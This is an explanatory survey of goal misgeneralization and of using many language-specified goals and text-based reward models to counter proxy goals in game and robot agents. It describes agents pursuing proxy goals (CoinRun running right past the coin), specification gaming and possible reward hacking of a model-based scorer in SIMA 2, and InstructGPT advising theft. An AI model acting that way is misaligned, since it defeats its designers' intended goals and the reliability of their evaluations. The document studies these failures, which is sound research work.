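# Training on many language-specified goals as a remedy for proxy goals

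## Proxy goals and policies that take written instructions

Goal misgeneralization is a machine learning failure in which a trained agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, even though its training reward was correct. One proposed remedy is to train the agent on many goals, each written in words, so that no single wrong goal keeps earning reward. The standard example of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game.

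In the game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network agent to play it from the pixels on the screen. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which also ended the level. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random reachable places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

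The agent picked up some coins, which might suggest a weak interest in them. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and checked this by making the coin invisible. The average reward hardly changed, so the agent had been bumping into coins by accident.

In an ordinary level, moving right and heading for the end wall look the same, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached that wall 114 times and continued through it every time, which suggests that it had learned to move right. The network's critic (a second output that estimates future reward) had learned a different proxy for the coin. It gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them.

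This agent trained on 100,000 levels that differed in layout and dangers, which is presumably why its skills carried over so well, but the coin was always in the same place. Placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels makes the failure much rarer, so the problem was the kind of variety in the levels and hardly at all the amount.

### Competent, correctly rewarded and still wrong

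Langosco and colleagues say that an agent trained on a reward $R$ misgeneralizes its goal if, in a changed environment, it earns little of that reward because it goes on acting capably while appearing to optimize some other reward $R'$. "Capably" is the hard word here. To pin it down they compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what the policy did (a policy is the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does):

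$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first sum is the probability of the trajectory if something was pursuing a goal, averaged over possible goals. The second is its probability if a mechanical rule $d$, called a "device", was mapping inputs to movements. The weights $\eta$ are prior probabilities. Goal misgeneralization then means that reward is low in the new environment and that, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$.

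The test works as it should in a small grid world. It gives a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a simulated walker that heads efficiently for the place where the goal used to be, and 0.07 to one that wanders at random until it hits a single memorized route. But the calculations quickly become intractable in anything larger, and it is hard to choose a prior over goals. For CoinRun, the researchers instead proposed a goal that fit the behaviour and tested it against alternatives, as with the permeable wall.

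Shah and colleagues' definition is looser in that it covers any learning system, with or without a reward, and stricter in that the system must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation. They provisionally count a system as able if a little tuning would get it to do so. If it is not able, the failure is one of capability. A system can have a goal under this definition without representing it internally or desiring it. Saying that the CoinRun agent has the goal of moving right means that its behaviour performs that task well.

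One example shows the difference between a wrong goal and incompetence. An agent in a simulated 3D world has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know in advance. During training, an expert bot is often present and visits them in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. If the agent's view of the world is turned upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map, which is only incompetence. If the expert is replaced with a bot that visits the spheres in a bad order, the agent competently follows that bot, incurs repeated penalties and does far worse than an agent moving at random. It does this even though its observations include its past reward, so it can see the penalties.

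A wrong reward causes a different problem, usually called specification gaming. If the designers of CoinRun had rewarded the agent for distance travelled to the right, an agent that ran past the coin would have been doing exactly what they rewarded. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent that games its specification scores well on the reward function, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly on the reward that trained it. In goal misgeneralization, the feedback was correct for the situations it covered, but more than one goal fitted it.

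Outside video games, it can be hard to tell whether bad behavior comes from faulty feedback or from a model generalizing good feedback badly. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. The post *more examples of goal misgeneralization* suggests asking how the human raters would have reacted if the model had politely declined. If they would have preferred that, the model generalized badly; if not, the feedback was at fault. The answer is unclear here because the raters were told to put helpfulness first during training.

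### Why a proxy goal survives training

A proxy goal is a goal that earned reward in training only because it coincided with the intended one. "Get to the right-hand end" is a proxy goal for "get the coin". Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make the coincidence precise by sorting training levels. Their running example is a mouse in a maze whose cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so that "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". Write $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under the true goal $R$, and $\tilde R$ for the proxy. A level fails to distinguish the two goals when

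$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

that is, when every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the true goal. Such a level can never teach the mouse that the corner is the wrong target. Only a distinguishing level can, one where some ideal corner-seeker does badly by the standard of the cheese.

Training can fail to rule out a policy that always pursues the proxy if too few levels are distinguishing. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing. Such a policy loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. In practice, training stops when the average return is close to the best possible, say within $\varepsilon$. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, the policy is good enough for training to stop. With one distinguishing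 level in a thousand, pursuing the proxy lowers the average return by at most 0.001. In CoinRun, where the coin was at the end of every training level, pursuing the proxy did not reduce the return.

This result establishes only that such a policy is possible. Whether training finds it depends on other factors. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is easier to learn, either because it relies on simpler features or because the agent achieves it more often. Another of their games rewards the agent only for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was nearly always worth doing. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless.

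It is hard to predict which proxy an agent will learn, even in toy settings. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek coloured shapes in small mazes and tested them on 276 pairings of objects, most of which were new to them. These agents tended to favour shape over colour. Their choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Goals from an early stage of training also persisted after a second stage had rewarded something else. Agents therefore carry coherent preferences into new situations,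 but which features they prefer depends on details of the images, the network and the training history. Because a designer will often not know which proxy to guard against, a remedy that works without anyone identifying the proxy first is attractive.

### Putting the goal in the input

The CoinRun agent had no way of being told what to do. Its policy was a distribution over actions given an observation, $\pi(a \mid o)$, and everything about the goal had to be in the network's weights. A language-conditioned policy has a second input, a written instruction $\ell$:

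$$\pi(a \mid o, \ell)$$

The same scene can now call for different actions depending on the instruction, but the formula doesn't guarantee that the policy's actions will change with the instruction. If they don't, so that $\pi(a \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o)$, the policy is instruction-blind.

The two main ways to train such a policy are imitation learning and reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, people perform the tasks, usually by steering the robot remotely, and the network learns to output the action the person took in each recorded situation. In reinforcement learning, the network acts for itself and receives a reward when it does well, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The CoinRun agent was trained this way. Imitation learning has no reward, but it can still produce something very like a proxy goal if the network learns a rule that predicts what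 the demonstrator did but wasn't the reason they did it.

The largest language-conditioned policies today are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which control robots. Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, define a VLA as a system that requires both visual observations and natural-language instructions and directly generates the robot's control commands. This excludes systems in which a language model only selects from predefined skills. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, use the term more narrowly, for a vision-language model that is pretrained on images and text from the web and then trained to output actions. They consider Google's RT-2 (2023), which expressed robot movements as text tokens, the first VLA. Kawaharazuka and colleagues also count its predecessor, RT-1, as a VLA, while Kadam and Parsa consider it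 only a forerunner. Both surveys treat the pretrained base as the normal design now.

Notation varies slightly between papers. *FoveaVLA* (2026) uses $\pi_\theta(A_t \mid o_t, \ell)$, where $\theta$ is the network's weights and $A_t$ is a "chunk", a short sequence of future actions that the model predicts at once. The observation $o_t$ includes camera images and the robot's own state, such as its joint angles. These models usually learn by imitation, and according to Kadam and Parsa, reinforcement learning from a robot's own attempts has only recently become practical at scale.

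VLAs are useful evidence because they already train on many written tasks. RT-1's data covered about 700 tasks in roughly 130,000 recorded episodes, and OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, trained on 970,000 episodes. If training on varied instructions were enough to make a policy follow its instructions, these models should do so.

### The proposal

Suppose every CoinRun level contained a coin, a gem and a crate, their positions varied between levels, and each episode began with a sentence naming one of them. Any fixed habit, such as running to the right or always going to the coin, would succeed only when it happened to lead to the named object. If the goal changes between episodes and only the text identifies it, a fixed proxy should stop earning reward reliably, and the policy that earns the most reward is one that follows its instruction. The designer does not need to predict the proxy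 in advance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite work in this direction by Starace (2023), who gave a goal-conditioned agent natural-language task descriptions in the hope of biasing it towards the intended goal. The idea has become more practical now that pretrained models can judge whether a scene matches a written description, because designers can add thousands of goals without programming a reward for each.

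Whether this works depends partly on whether the policy uses the text at all. An instruction can be present in every episode without affecting what the policy does. Kadam and Parsa reviewed a set of robustness tests and report that many vision-language-action models (VLAs) largely ignore their instructions.

The other question is whether a policy that reads the text interprets it as its author intended. If "get the coin" always came with a coin at the right-hand end of the level during training, and "get the gem" always came with a gem at the top of a ladder, the agent would have to read the sentence to know where to go, and changing the sentence would change its behaviour, as it should. But the agent could still have learned that "coin" means *right* and "gem" means *up*. Such an agent would run past a coin in the middle of the level, even when told to get it.

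## Rewards computed from text and the agents trained on them

CoinRun can reward an agent for reaching the coin because the game keeps track of where the coin is. Other goals are hard to check in code even with full access to the simulation. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, give the example of building a house. A text-based reward needs no such check, because a pretrained model compares an image with the written goal.

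### How CLIP becomes a reward

Baumli and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions. Its image encoder, $f$, converts a picture into a long list of numbers called an embedding, and its text encoder, $g$, does the same for a sentence. Training makes the embeddings of matching pictures and sentences more similar and those of mismatched ones less similar, so the similarity between a picture's embedding and a sentence's indicates how well the sentence describes the picture.

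After each action, the reward model embeds the new observation $o$ and the goal $l$ and computes their cosine similarity, $f(o)\cdot g(l)$. On its own, a similarity of 0.28 means little. The model therefore computes the similarity for other goals too, and applies a softmax, which turns the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_{o,l}=\frac{\exp\big(f(o)\cdot g(l)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{l'}\exp\big(f(o)\cdot g(l')/\tau\big)}$$

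The sum runs over the goal itself and the alternatives. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much a small lead in similarity counts: the lower it is, the closer the leader's probability gets to 1. The researchers drew the alternatives at random from the environment's list of tasks and then kept them fixed throughout training, so that the same picture and goal would always earn the same reward. Finally, the model compares the probability with a threshold $\beta$:

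$$r(o,l)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p_{o,l}>\beta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An episode ended as soon as the reward was 1, or when time ran out.

Suppose the goal is "find the mug", the alternatives are a plate, a banana and a toy train, $\tau=0.02$ and $\beta=0.8$ (all the numbers here are invented). The agent is looking at a mug, and the similarities are 0.28 for the mug, 0.24 for the plate, 0.22 for the banana and 0.20 for the train. Dividing by $\tau$ gives 14, 12, 11 and 10, so

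$$p=\frac{e^{14}}{e^{14}+e^{12}+e^{11}+e^{10}}\approx 0.83,$$

which is above the threshold, and the agent gets its reward.

Now suppose the agent is looking at a bowl. A bowl is a bit like a mug, so the similarities might be 0.25, 0.21, 0.19 and 0.18. The probability of "mug" is then 0.82, and the agent gets its reward again, this time for the wrong object. If the list of alternatives had included "find the bowl", with a similarity of 0.29, the probability of "mug" would have been only 0.12. The reward compares descriptions, so a wrong object can pass if nothing else on the list describes it better.

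### Agents in a simulated house and on a phone

The policy trained on this reward started with random weights and received both the image and the goal text. CLIP stayed frozen. The simulator could compute the true reward, but the researchers used it only for evaluation.

The first environment was Playhouse, a computer-generated home seen in first person, where the agent had to find an object, lift one, or pick one up and put it near another. The second was an emulated Android phone, on which the agent had to open one of ten common apps or, in a harder version, one of those ten or fifty less familiar ones. Baumli and colleagues trained a separate agent for each environment and family of tasks, so when they describe a single agent that can solve thousands of language goals, they mean one policy for all the goals within a family. The thousands of goals must come from Playhouse.

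As training raised the CLIP reward, the true reward on held-out goals rose with it. CLIP's mistakes left a steady gap between the two, but within their training budget the researchers did not see reward hacking, which they define as the true reward falling while the CLIP reward keeps rising. As CLIP grew from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, it became more accurate on a fixed set of recorded episodes, and the agents trained on its rewards did better on held-out goals.

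The wording of the goal also mattered. In the Android tasks, a description of the finished state, "Screenshot of [app] on Android", made a better reward than the command "Open [app]". Baumli and colleagues suspect this is because CLIP learned from captions, which describe what is in a picture.

These agents were probably reading their goals, since only the text specified which object to find, but their success alone doesn't establish this. The episode ended on success, so an agent that ignored the text could have walked from object to object until it reached the right one. It would have been slower than an agent that read the goal and would have run out of time more often, but it would still have succeeded sometimes.

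Baumli and colleagues also didn't test what happens when a cue in the scene points to one task and the text specifies another. Held-out goals test whether the policy can handle new sentences, but not what it would do in a room where one particular object had nearly always been the target during training.

### One sentence per behaviour

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, also used CLIP, but for one behaviour at a time. They rewarded a simulated humanoid with the cosine similarity between a sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and a picture of the humanoid's current pose. They used no list of alternative goals and no threshold.

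They improved this reward with a second sentence describing the neutral state, in this case just "a humanoid robot". Let $\mathbf{s}$, $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ be the embeddings of the picture, the goal and the neutral sentence, each scaled to length 1, and let $L$ be the line through $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$. The reward becomes

$$R(s)=1-\tfrac12\big\|\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\mathbf{s}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{g}\big\|^2 .$$

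With $\alpha=0$ this is the plain cosine similarity again, since $\|\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{g}\|^2=2-2\,\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{g}$ for vectors of length 1. With $\alpha=1$, only the picture's position along the line from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling" counts. Intermediate values mostly worked best, perhaps because the line doesn't capture everything relevant about the pose.

Rocamonde and colleagues tried to teach a simulated humanoid eight poses, and it learned five: kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. One of the researchers watched 100 attempts at each pose and counted an attempt as successful if the robot held the pose for at least half of the time steps. Those five poses scored 100%, hands on hips scored 64%, and standing on one leg and crossing the arms both scored zero. The poses the researchers showcase were learnable only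 with the largest publicly available CLIP model. The look of the simulation also mattered, since training on a simple task where a car has to get up a hill failed until they gave the hill and the car realistic textures.

In this set-up the sentence affects only the reward, and the policy never receives it. The kneeling policy is therefore like the CoinRun agent. Its goal is entirely in its weights, and its training included no other goals for which pursuing a proxy would fail. Text-based rewards make goals easy to specify, but that helps against proxy goals only if the policy also receives the text and the text varies during training.

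### Reward models trained on robot data

Newer methods have mostly replaced off-the-shelf CLIP as a reward. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that use pretrained models to judge robot behaviour. The early ones measured how well an image or video matched a description. Many recent ones further train a larger vision-language model on robot videos from many tasks, so that it can estimate the robot's progress as well as whether the task is finished.

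Large robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so they give such a model few examples of failure to learn from. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) created failures from successful demonstrations by keeping the video and changing the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a complete failure for "clean the pot on the stove". The team also cut videos short, so that the robot never finished. Each example got a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion).

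When the instruction changes but the video stays the same, only the text can explain the difference in score, so a reward model that ignores the text can't learn the right answers. The smaller of the two models, with 4 billion parameters, had an average error of 0.845 on the 1–5 scale when trained with both kinds of artificial failure (changed instructions and shortened videos). The error was 1.075 without the shortened videos and 1.450 without either kind.

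The full training set contained 45,072 episode-score pairs. The test set had 2,831 episodes, all checked by a person, and no task description appeared in both sets. On this test, the larger model, with 8 billion parameters, had an average error of 0.665, the lowest of 22 models. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically to reason about robots, had an error of 0.906.

Lee and colleagues then used the larger model to train a real robot arm on two tasks that neither the arm's policy nor the reward model had seen. The starting policy had learned many tasks from demonstrations, and reinforcement learning improved it on each new task. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

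| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

A model that reads a task description can now provide much of what a human judge would, even on a new task. Twenty trials is a small number, but the differences between the top and bottom rows are large. The ranking also fits the simulation results, where more accurate reward models produced better policies (a correlation of 0.83).

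A couple of months later, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (*Robometer*, 2026) trained a reward model on more than a million recorded attempts by people and 21 kinds of robot. Real failures are hard to score, so they included them by asking the model only which of two attempts was better. They also paired videos of different tasks, kept the instruction for one and gave the other a progress score of zero throughout, so that doing the wrong task well would get no reward. For testing, they collected 976 new recordings at three institutions, using six kinds of body, including human hands. Three of the six were absent from the training data.

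When Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used Robometer to train a robot arm on a single-stage task, success rose from 20% to 85% in 45 minutes or less. With the smaller RoboReward model, it reached 55%. They attribute the difference to RoboReward often giving the maximum score for an unrelated task, such as picking up the wrong object, which ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake. Training RoboReward on successful videos with changed instructions had apparently taught it to take instructions into account, but not reliably enough for a policy that was learning from its scores. An agent that gets the maximum score for picking up the wrong object also has less incentive to learn which object its instruction names.

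These models still struggle to detect wrong objects and wrong destinations. In their survey, Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators, including current general-purpose models such as GPT-6.1 Sol, on 1,117 videos of real robots performing 52 tasks. The best evaluators were good at comparing whole attempts. On at least three quarters of the tasks, they gave the highest score to the most complete attempt, which random choice would pick less than half the time. They were much less reliable at following an attempt as it unfolded. None of the evaluators built specially for robots registered more than half of the setbacks in which a robot put something in the wrong place, leaving the task further from completion. General-purpose models did worse on these setbacks, although they were fairly good at noticing when a robot dropped something. Unlike a drop, a neat placement in the wrong box looks like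 progress unless the evaluator checks the box against the instruction.

None of the evaluators could report that the camera didn't show enough to decide. Most of those that compared two images at a time reported progress even when the views contained no evidence about the task.

Another limitation of the robot experiments is that they don't test whether training one policy on many language-specified goals makes it follow its instructions. The reward models cover many tasks, but the researchers used them to improve a policy on one task at a time.

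### SIMA 2: practising on tasks that a model sets

The agent closest to the proposal is SIMA 2, which acts in 3D games (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, *SIMA 2*, 2025). It sees the screen, receives a written instruction and outputs keyboard and mouse actions. It is a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, trained further in ten environments: seven commercial games and three research simulations, including Playhouse.

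Most of the training data came from people playing games. Some players later described what they had been doing. In other sessions, one person gave live instructions and a second person carried them out, so the instructions caused the actions. The agent was then trained with reinforcement learning on tasks that each had a saved game state, an instruction and a programmed check for success. Its basic skills therefore came from human play and conventional rewards.

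Those skills carried over to games that the agent had never played. SIMA 2 succeeded at least once on 26 of 50 Minecraft tasks, which covered combat, gathering materials and crafting, whereas its predecessor succeeded on two. Minecraft is also hard for people new to it, and those who had played other video games succeeded on about 19% of a sample of 16 tasks at their first attempt.

The researchers used text-based rewards when they let SIMA 2 practise by itself in an unfamiliar game. One Gemini model proposed a task that seemed achievable in the current situation. SIMA 2 attempted it, and another Gemini model scored a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent then trained on its own scored attempts. The researchers had adjusted the scoring instructions so that the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos. The score also depended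 on whether the agent avoided unnecessary actions, so an agent that tries everything in turn until something works should score lower.

The first test of this loop was in ASKA, a Viking survival game, with a fixed list of tasks such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 initially succeeded on less than a quarter of them. After several rounds of practice, its average score on every task was above 50, and its overall average was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game. But the same Gemini-based scorer produced both the training reward and these results, so some of the improvement may come from learning to get high scores without mastering the tasks.

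Other evidence suggests that at least some of the improvement was real. The agent learned to use ASKA's unfamiliar crafting menu by practising tasks that Gemini proposed during play. When the researchers guided it through the game by hand, it got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. The agent also practised in photorealistic city scenes generated by another model, Genie 3, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores also improved on most of the held-out tasks, which were set in natural landscapes, but Gemini assigned those scores too.

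Generating tasks this way makes variety easy to produce, but a model that generates tasks to suit the current scene will tend to generate similar tasks for similar scenes. If nearly every scene with a berry bush comes with an instruction to gather berries, an agent could earn most of the available reward by gathering berries on sight. Counting the different instructions would not reveal this problem, because it depends on how often the same scene is paired with different instructions.

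### A poor result for language in Minecraft

Training on a large variety of goals doesn't require natural language. DeepMind's XLand project (2021) trained agents on millions of generated tasks in 3D worlds, with goals that combined simple relations, such as holding an object or being near one. The simulator could check these relations exactly, so no model had to interpret a sentence.

Cai, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents*, argue that language is a bad way to specify the goal for some tasks. They generated about 100,000 Minecraft tasks in which an agent had to approach, break, use or hunt a particular target. Instead of a sentence, the agent got a picture of the target from a different viewpoint, with the target outlined, and a label for the type of interaction. Reinforcement learning raised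 the average success rate of a policy trained by imitation from 7% to 28%, and its success rate in archery from under 1% to 28%.

The researchers then trained STEVE-1, an earlier Minecraft agent that follows written instructions, with the same reinforcement learning, but its success rate stayed close to zero. They give two main reasons. First, language is ambiguous about fine spatial relationships, which makes it hard to specify exactly which object is meant and to check success automatically on a large scale. Second, when the target is out of sight, a sentence doesn't help the agent look for it, while a picture can include a hill or a building that the agent recognizes from where it is standing.

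This is a serious objection to using language for goals of this kind, but the evidence for it comes from a single language agent, STEVE-1, which dates from 2023. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes succeeds. Cai and colleagues report that agents without any prior training also failed, so STEVE-1 may have failed because it started out too weak, and not because its goals were given in language. The rewards also came from the simulator, which detected changes to the target block, so the experiment did not test text-based rewards.

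The tasks favoured pictures because, when only one of twenty nearby logs earns a reward, an agent told to "break the log" can't work out which one by reading the instruction more carefully. In SIMA 2's Minecraft tasks, by contrast, any spider or lump of coal would do. Similarly, when Cai and colleagues compared Minecraft agents, most earlier agents had some success when any tree or sheep would do, or when the specific target was in view. Only the agent trained on their marked pictures succeeded when the specific target was out of view, and it did so 48% of the time.

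## The argument that many goals force a policy to read its instruction

A designer who can reward any written goal can train one policy on thousands of them. The argument that such a policy will have to read its instruction has four premises:

1. The scene does not reveal the goal.
2. Different goals need different actions.
3. The reward tells the goals apart.
4. Training finds the policy that earns more.

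The conclusion is that the trained policy's actions depend on its instruction.

Suppose a policy is in a room with a mug, a plate, a banana and a toy train, and its instruction names one of them, chosen at random, for it to fetch. The room looks the same whichever object is named, and fetching the wrong one earns less reward, so training should favour a policy that reads the instruction over one that ignores it.

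*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines terms that make this more precise. An observation is "material" if hiding it from the agent lowers the highest reward the agent can attain. If some optimal policy ignored the instruction, it would earn the same reward with the text hidden, so the instruction would not be material. Every optimal policy must therefore respond to a material instruction, which the paper calls a "response incentive". The first three premises make the instruction material. The argument still needs the fourth, because a trained network may not be an optimal policy.

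### When the room gives the goal away

Suppose the designer writes a thousand tasks and sets each one in its own room. A policy can learn which task goes with which room and score 100% without reading the instructions. Adding another thousand tasks, each in its own new room, would not change this. But if four equally likely tasks share one room, a policy that ignores the instruction can do no better than always doing one of them, which scores 25%.

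More generally, let $p(\ell\mid v)$ be the share of episodes in scene $v$ that come with instruction $\ell$. If the policy gets one attempt, and doing one task never completes another, the highest success rate it can reach without reading is

$$\sum_v p(v)\,\max_{\ell}\,p(\ell\mid v).$$

The number of tasks doesn't appear in this formula. A thousand equally common tasks spread over 250 rooms, four to a room, give a ceiling of 25%, the same as four tasks in one room. If 900 of the tasks have their own rooms and the other 100 are placed four to a room, the ceiling is $0.9\times 1+0.1\times 0.25=92.5\%$. A policy can then ignore all thousand instructions and fail only 7.5% of the time.

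A result from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, matches this ceiling. One part of it, LIBERO-Goal, has ten tasks in a single scene (Yardımcı, 2026, *Heed*), so the ceiling is 10% if the tasks are equally common. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model without any text, and it scored 9.8% on LIBERO-Goal.

### How much an instruction can add

The same idea has a more general form in information theory. The entropy of the instruction given the scene measures how uncertain the instruction still is to someone who can see the scene:

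$$H(\ell\mid v)=-\sum_v p(v)\sum_{\ell}p(\ell\mid v)\log_2 p(\ell\mid v).$$

Four equally likely instructions in one room have an entropy of 2 bits, since two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the instruction. If one of the four comes up 95% of the time and the others share the other 5%, the entropy is only about 0.37 bits. If each room has only one possible task, the entropy is zero.

Now suppose the observer also sees the action $a$. The mutual information between instruction and action, given the scene, is the amount by which this reduces the uncertainty:

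$$I(a;\ell\mid v)=H(\ell\mid v)-H(\ell\mid v,a).$$

The last term is the uncertainty that remains, and it can't be negative. Therefore

$$I(a;\ell\mid v)\le H(\ell\mid v).$$

Given $v$, an action can't reveal more about the instruction than was still unknown. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals $H(a\mid v)-H(a\mid v,\ell)$, which is how much knowing the instruction helps to predict the action. The bound therefore limits how useful the instruction can be to a policy learning to predict a demonstrator's actions.

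Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, use this to compare two imitation learners. With the usual loss, which penalizes a policy for giving low probability to what the demonstrator did, the lowest loss a policy can reach is $H(a\mid v,\ell)$ if it reads the text and $H(a\mid v)$ if it sees only the scene. The gap between the two is exactly the mutual information. If $H(\ell\mid v)$ is at most some small number $\varepsilon$, then

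$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}\le\mathcal{L}_{\text{no text}}\le\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+\varepsilon,$$

so ignoring the instruction costs at most $\varepsilon$.

To estimate this number, Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the instruction from a single random frame of a demonstration. For LIBERO data with ten instructions, the remaining entropy was about $1.6\times10^{-9}$, which is effectively zero. For their own pick-and-place data, with 75 instructions, it was 0.072.

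The second figure is surprisingly low. Each of those episodes started with four objects on the table, and the robot had to pick up a randomly chosen one. That alone should leave an uncertainty of 2 bits, or 1.39 in the natural-logarithm units that such classifiers normally use. One likely reason for the difference is that the frames came from whole episodes. In many frames the arm must have been moving toward an object or already holding it, which shows what the task is. The classifier may also have memorized some of the 500 scenarios in the data.

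A policy may therefore be unable to infer the goal from the scene at the start of an episode but able to do so soon afterwards. *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "committed region" for the states in which only one instruction is possible. The researchers tested two VLAs, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$, on a pair of LIBERO tasks that differ only in which of two identical bowls the robot must fetch. When the instruction changed at the very start, the robot fetched the newly named bowl in all 80 trials. When it changed 15 steps later, still 20 to 40 steps before the gripper closed on anything, the robot fetched the newly named bowl in only 2 of 80.

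### What an entropy of zero means

The bound does not show that a model cannot learn to use its instruction, and the small gap in loss does not show that the trained model will ignore the text. Lian and colleagues draw the first conclusion, writing that when the scene determines the instruction, the mutual information must be zero, "theoretically preventing the model from learning" any link between instruction and action beyond what the scene already provides. Xu and colleagues draw the second.

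Suppose a policy always goes to the object its instruction names, but every room in the training set contains only one object. Anyone who sees the room can predict what the policy will do, so the mutual information is zero. Yet the policy does read its instruction, and in a room with two objects it would go to the one named. The mutual information depends only on the combinations of scene and instruction that occurred in training, so it doesn't show what the policy would do with others.

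Li and colleagues prove the correct version of the claim. Where the scene reveals the task, write $g(v)$ for the only instruction that ever accompanies scene $v$. For any policy $\pi$, construct a "deafened" copy that replaces whatever instruction it receives with the one the scene implies:

$$\tilde\pi(a\mid v,\ell)=\pi(a\mid v,g(v)).$$

In the training data $\ell$ always equals $g(v)$, so the two policies assign the same probability to every action and have the same loss. They differ only when someone gives an instruction that the scene doesn't imply, which the deafened copy ignores. More demonstrations of the same kind can't separate the two policies, because in all of them the scene implies the instruction. Which policy training produces therefore depends on other things, such as what the network learned beforehand and which features are easier for it to use.

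Some policies do come to depend on text they hardly need. On LIBERO-Spatial, where the scene nearly always identifies the task, Lian and colleagues' model without text succeeded 90.2% of the time. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested $\pi_0$ on the same tasks and found that it succeeded 96.8% of the time with its normal instructions but only 28.0% of the time with none.

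But a missing instruction is an unusual input, and it might disrupt even a policy that never made sensible use of the text. A more direct test is to name something else in the scene. When Fang and colleagues told $\pi_0$ to handle objects that had only been part of the background in these scenes, it touched the named object in 70.9% of attempts. It completed the task in only 34.4%, but it almost certainly wasn't instruction-blind. Presumably it had learned to connect words with objects in its earlier, broader training, and fine-tuning on LIBERO hadn't erased this.

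### Goals that need the same actions

High entropy doesn't guarantee that the instruction matters, because entropy is only an upper bound on the mutual information. Sixteen equally likely ways of saying "put the carrot on the plate" have an entropy of 4 bits. But they all call for the same actions, so the mutual information is zero, and a policy loses nothing by ignoring the wording. Using a language model to rephrase every instruction can therefore produce a very diverse set of sentences without giving the policy any reason to read them.

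Two goals can also share some of their actions. "Put the bowl on the stove" and "put the bowl in the drawer" both begin with reaching for the bowl. During the reach, the policy can't tell the destination from the arm's position, so it still has to get that from the text. In Li and colleagues' tests on LIBERO-Goal, $\pi_{0.5}$ followed every new instruction that changed only the object's destination, if the change came within the first 40 steps. When the new instruction named a different object, the policy followed only 12 of 48 changes at step 20.

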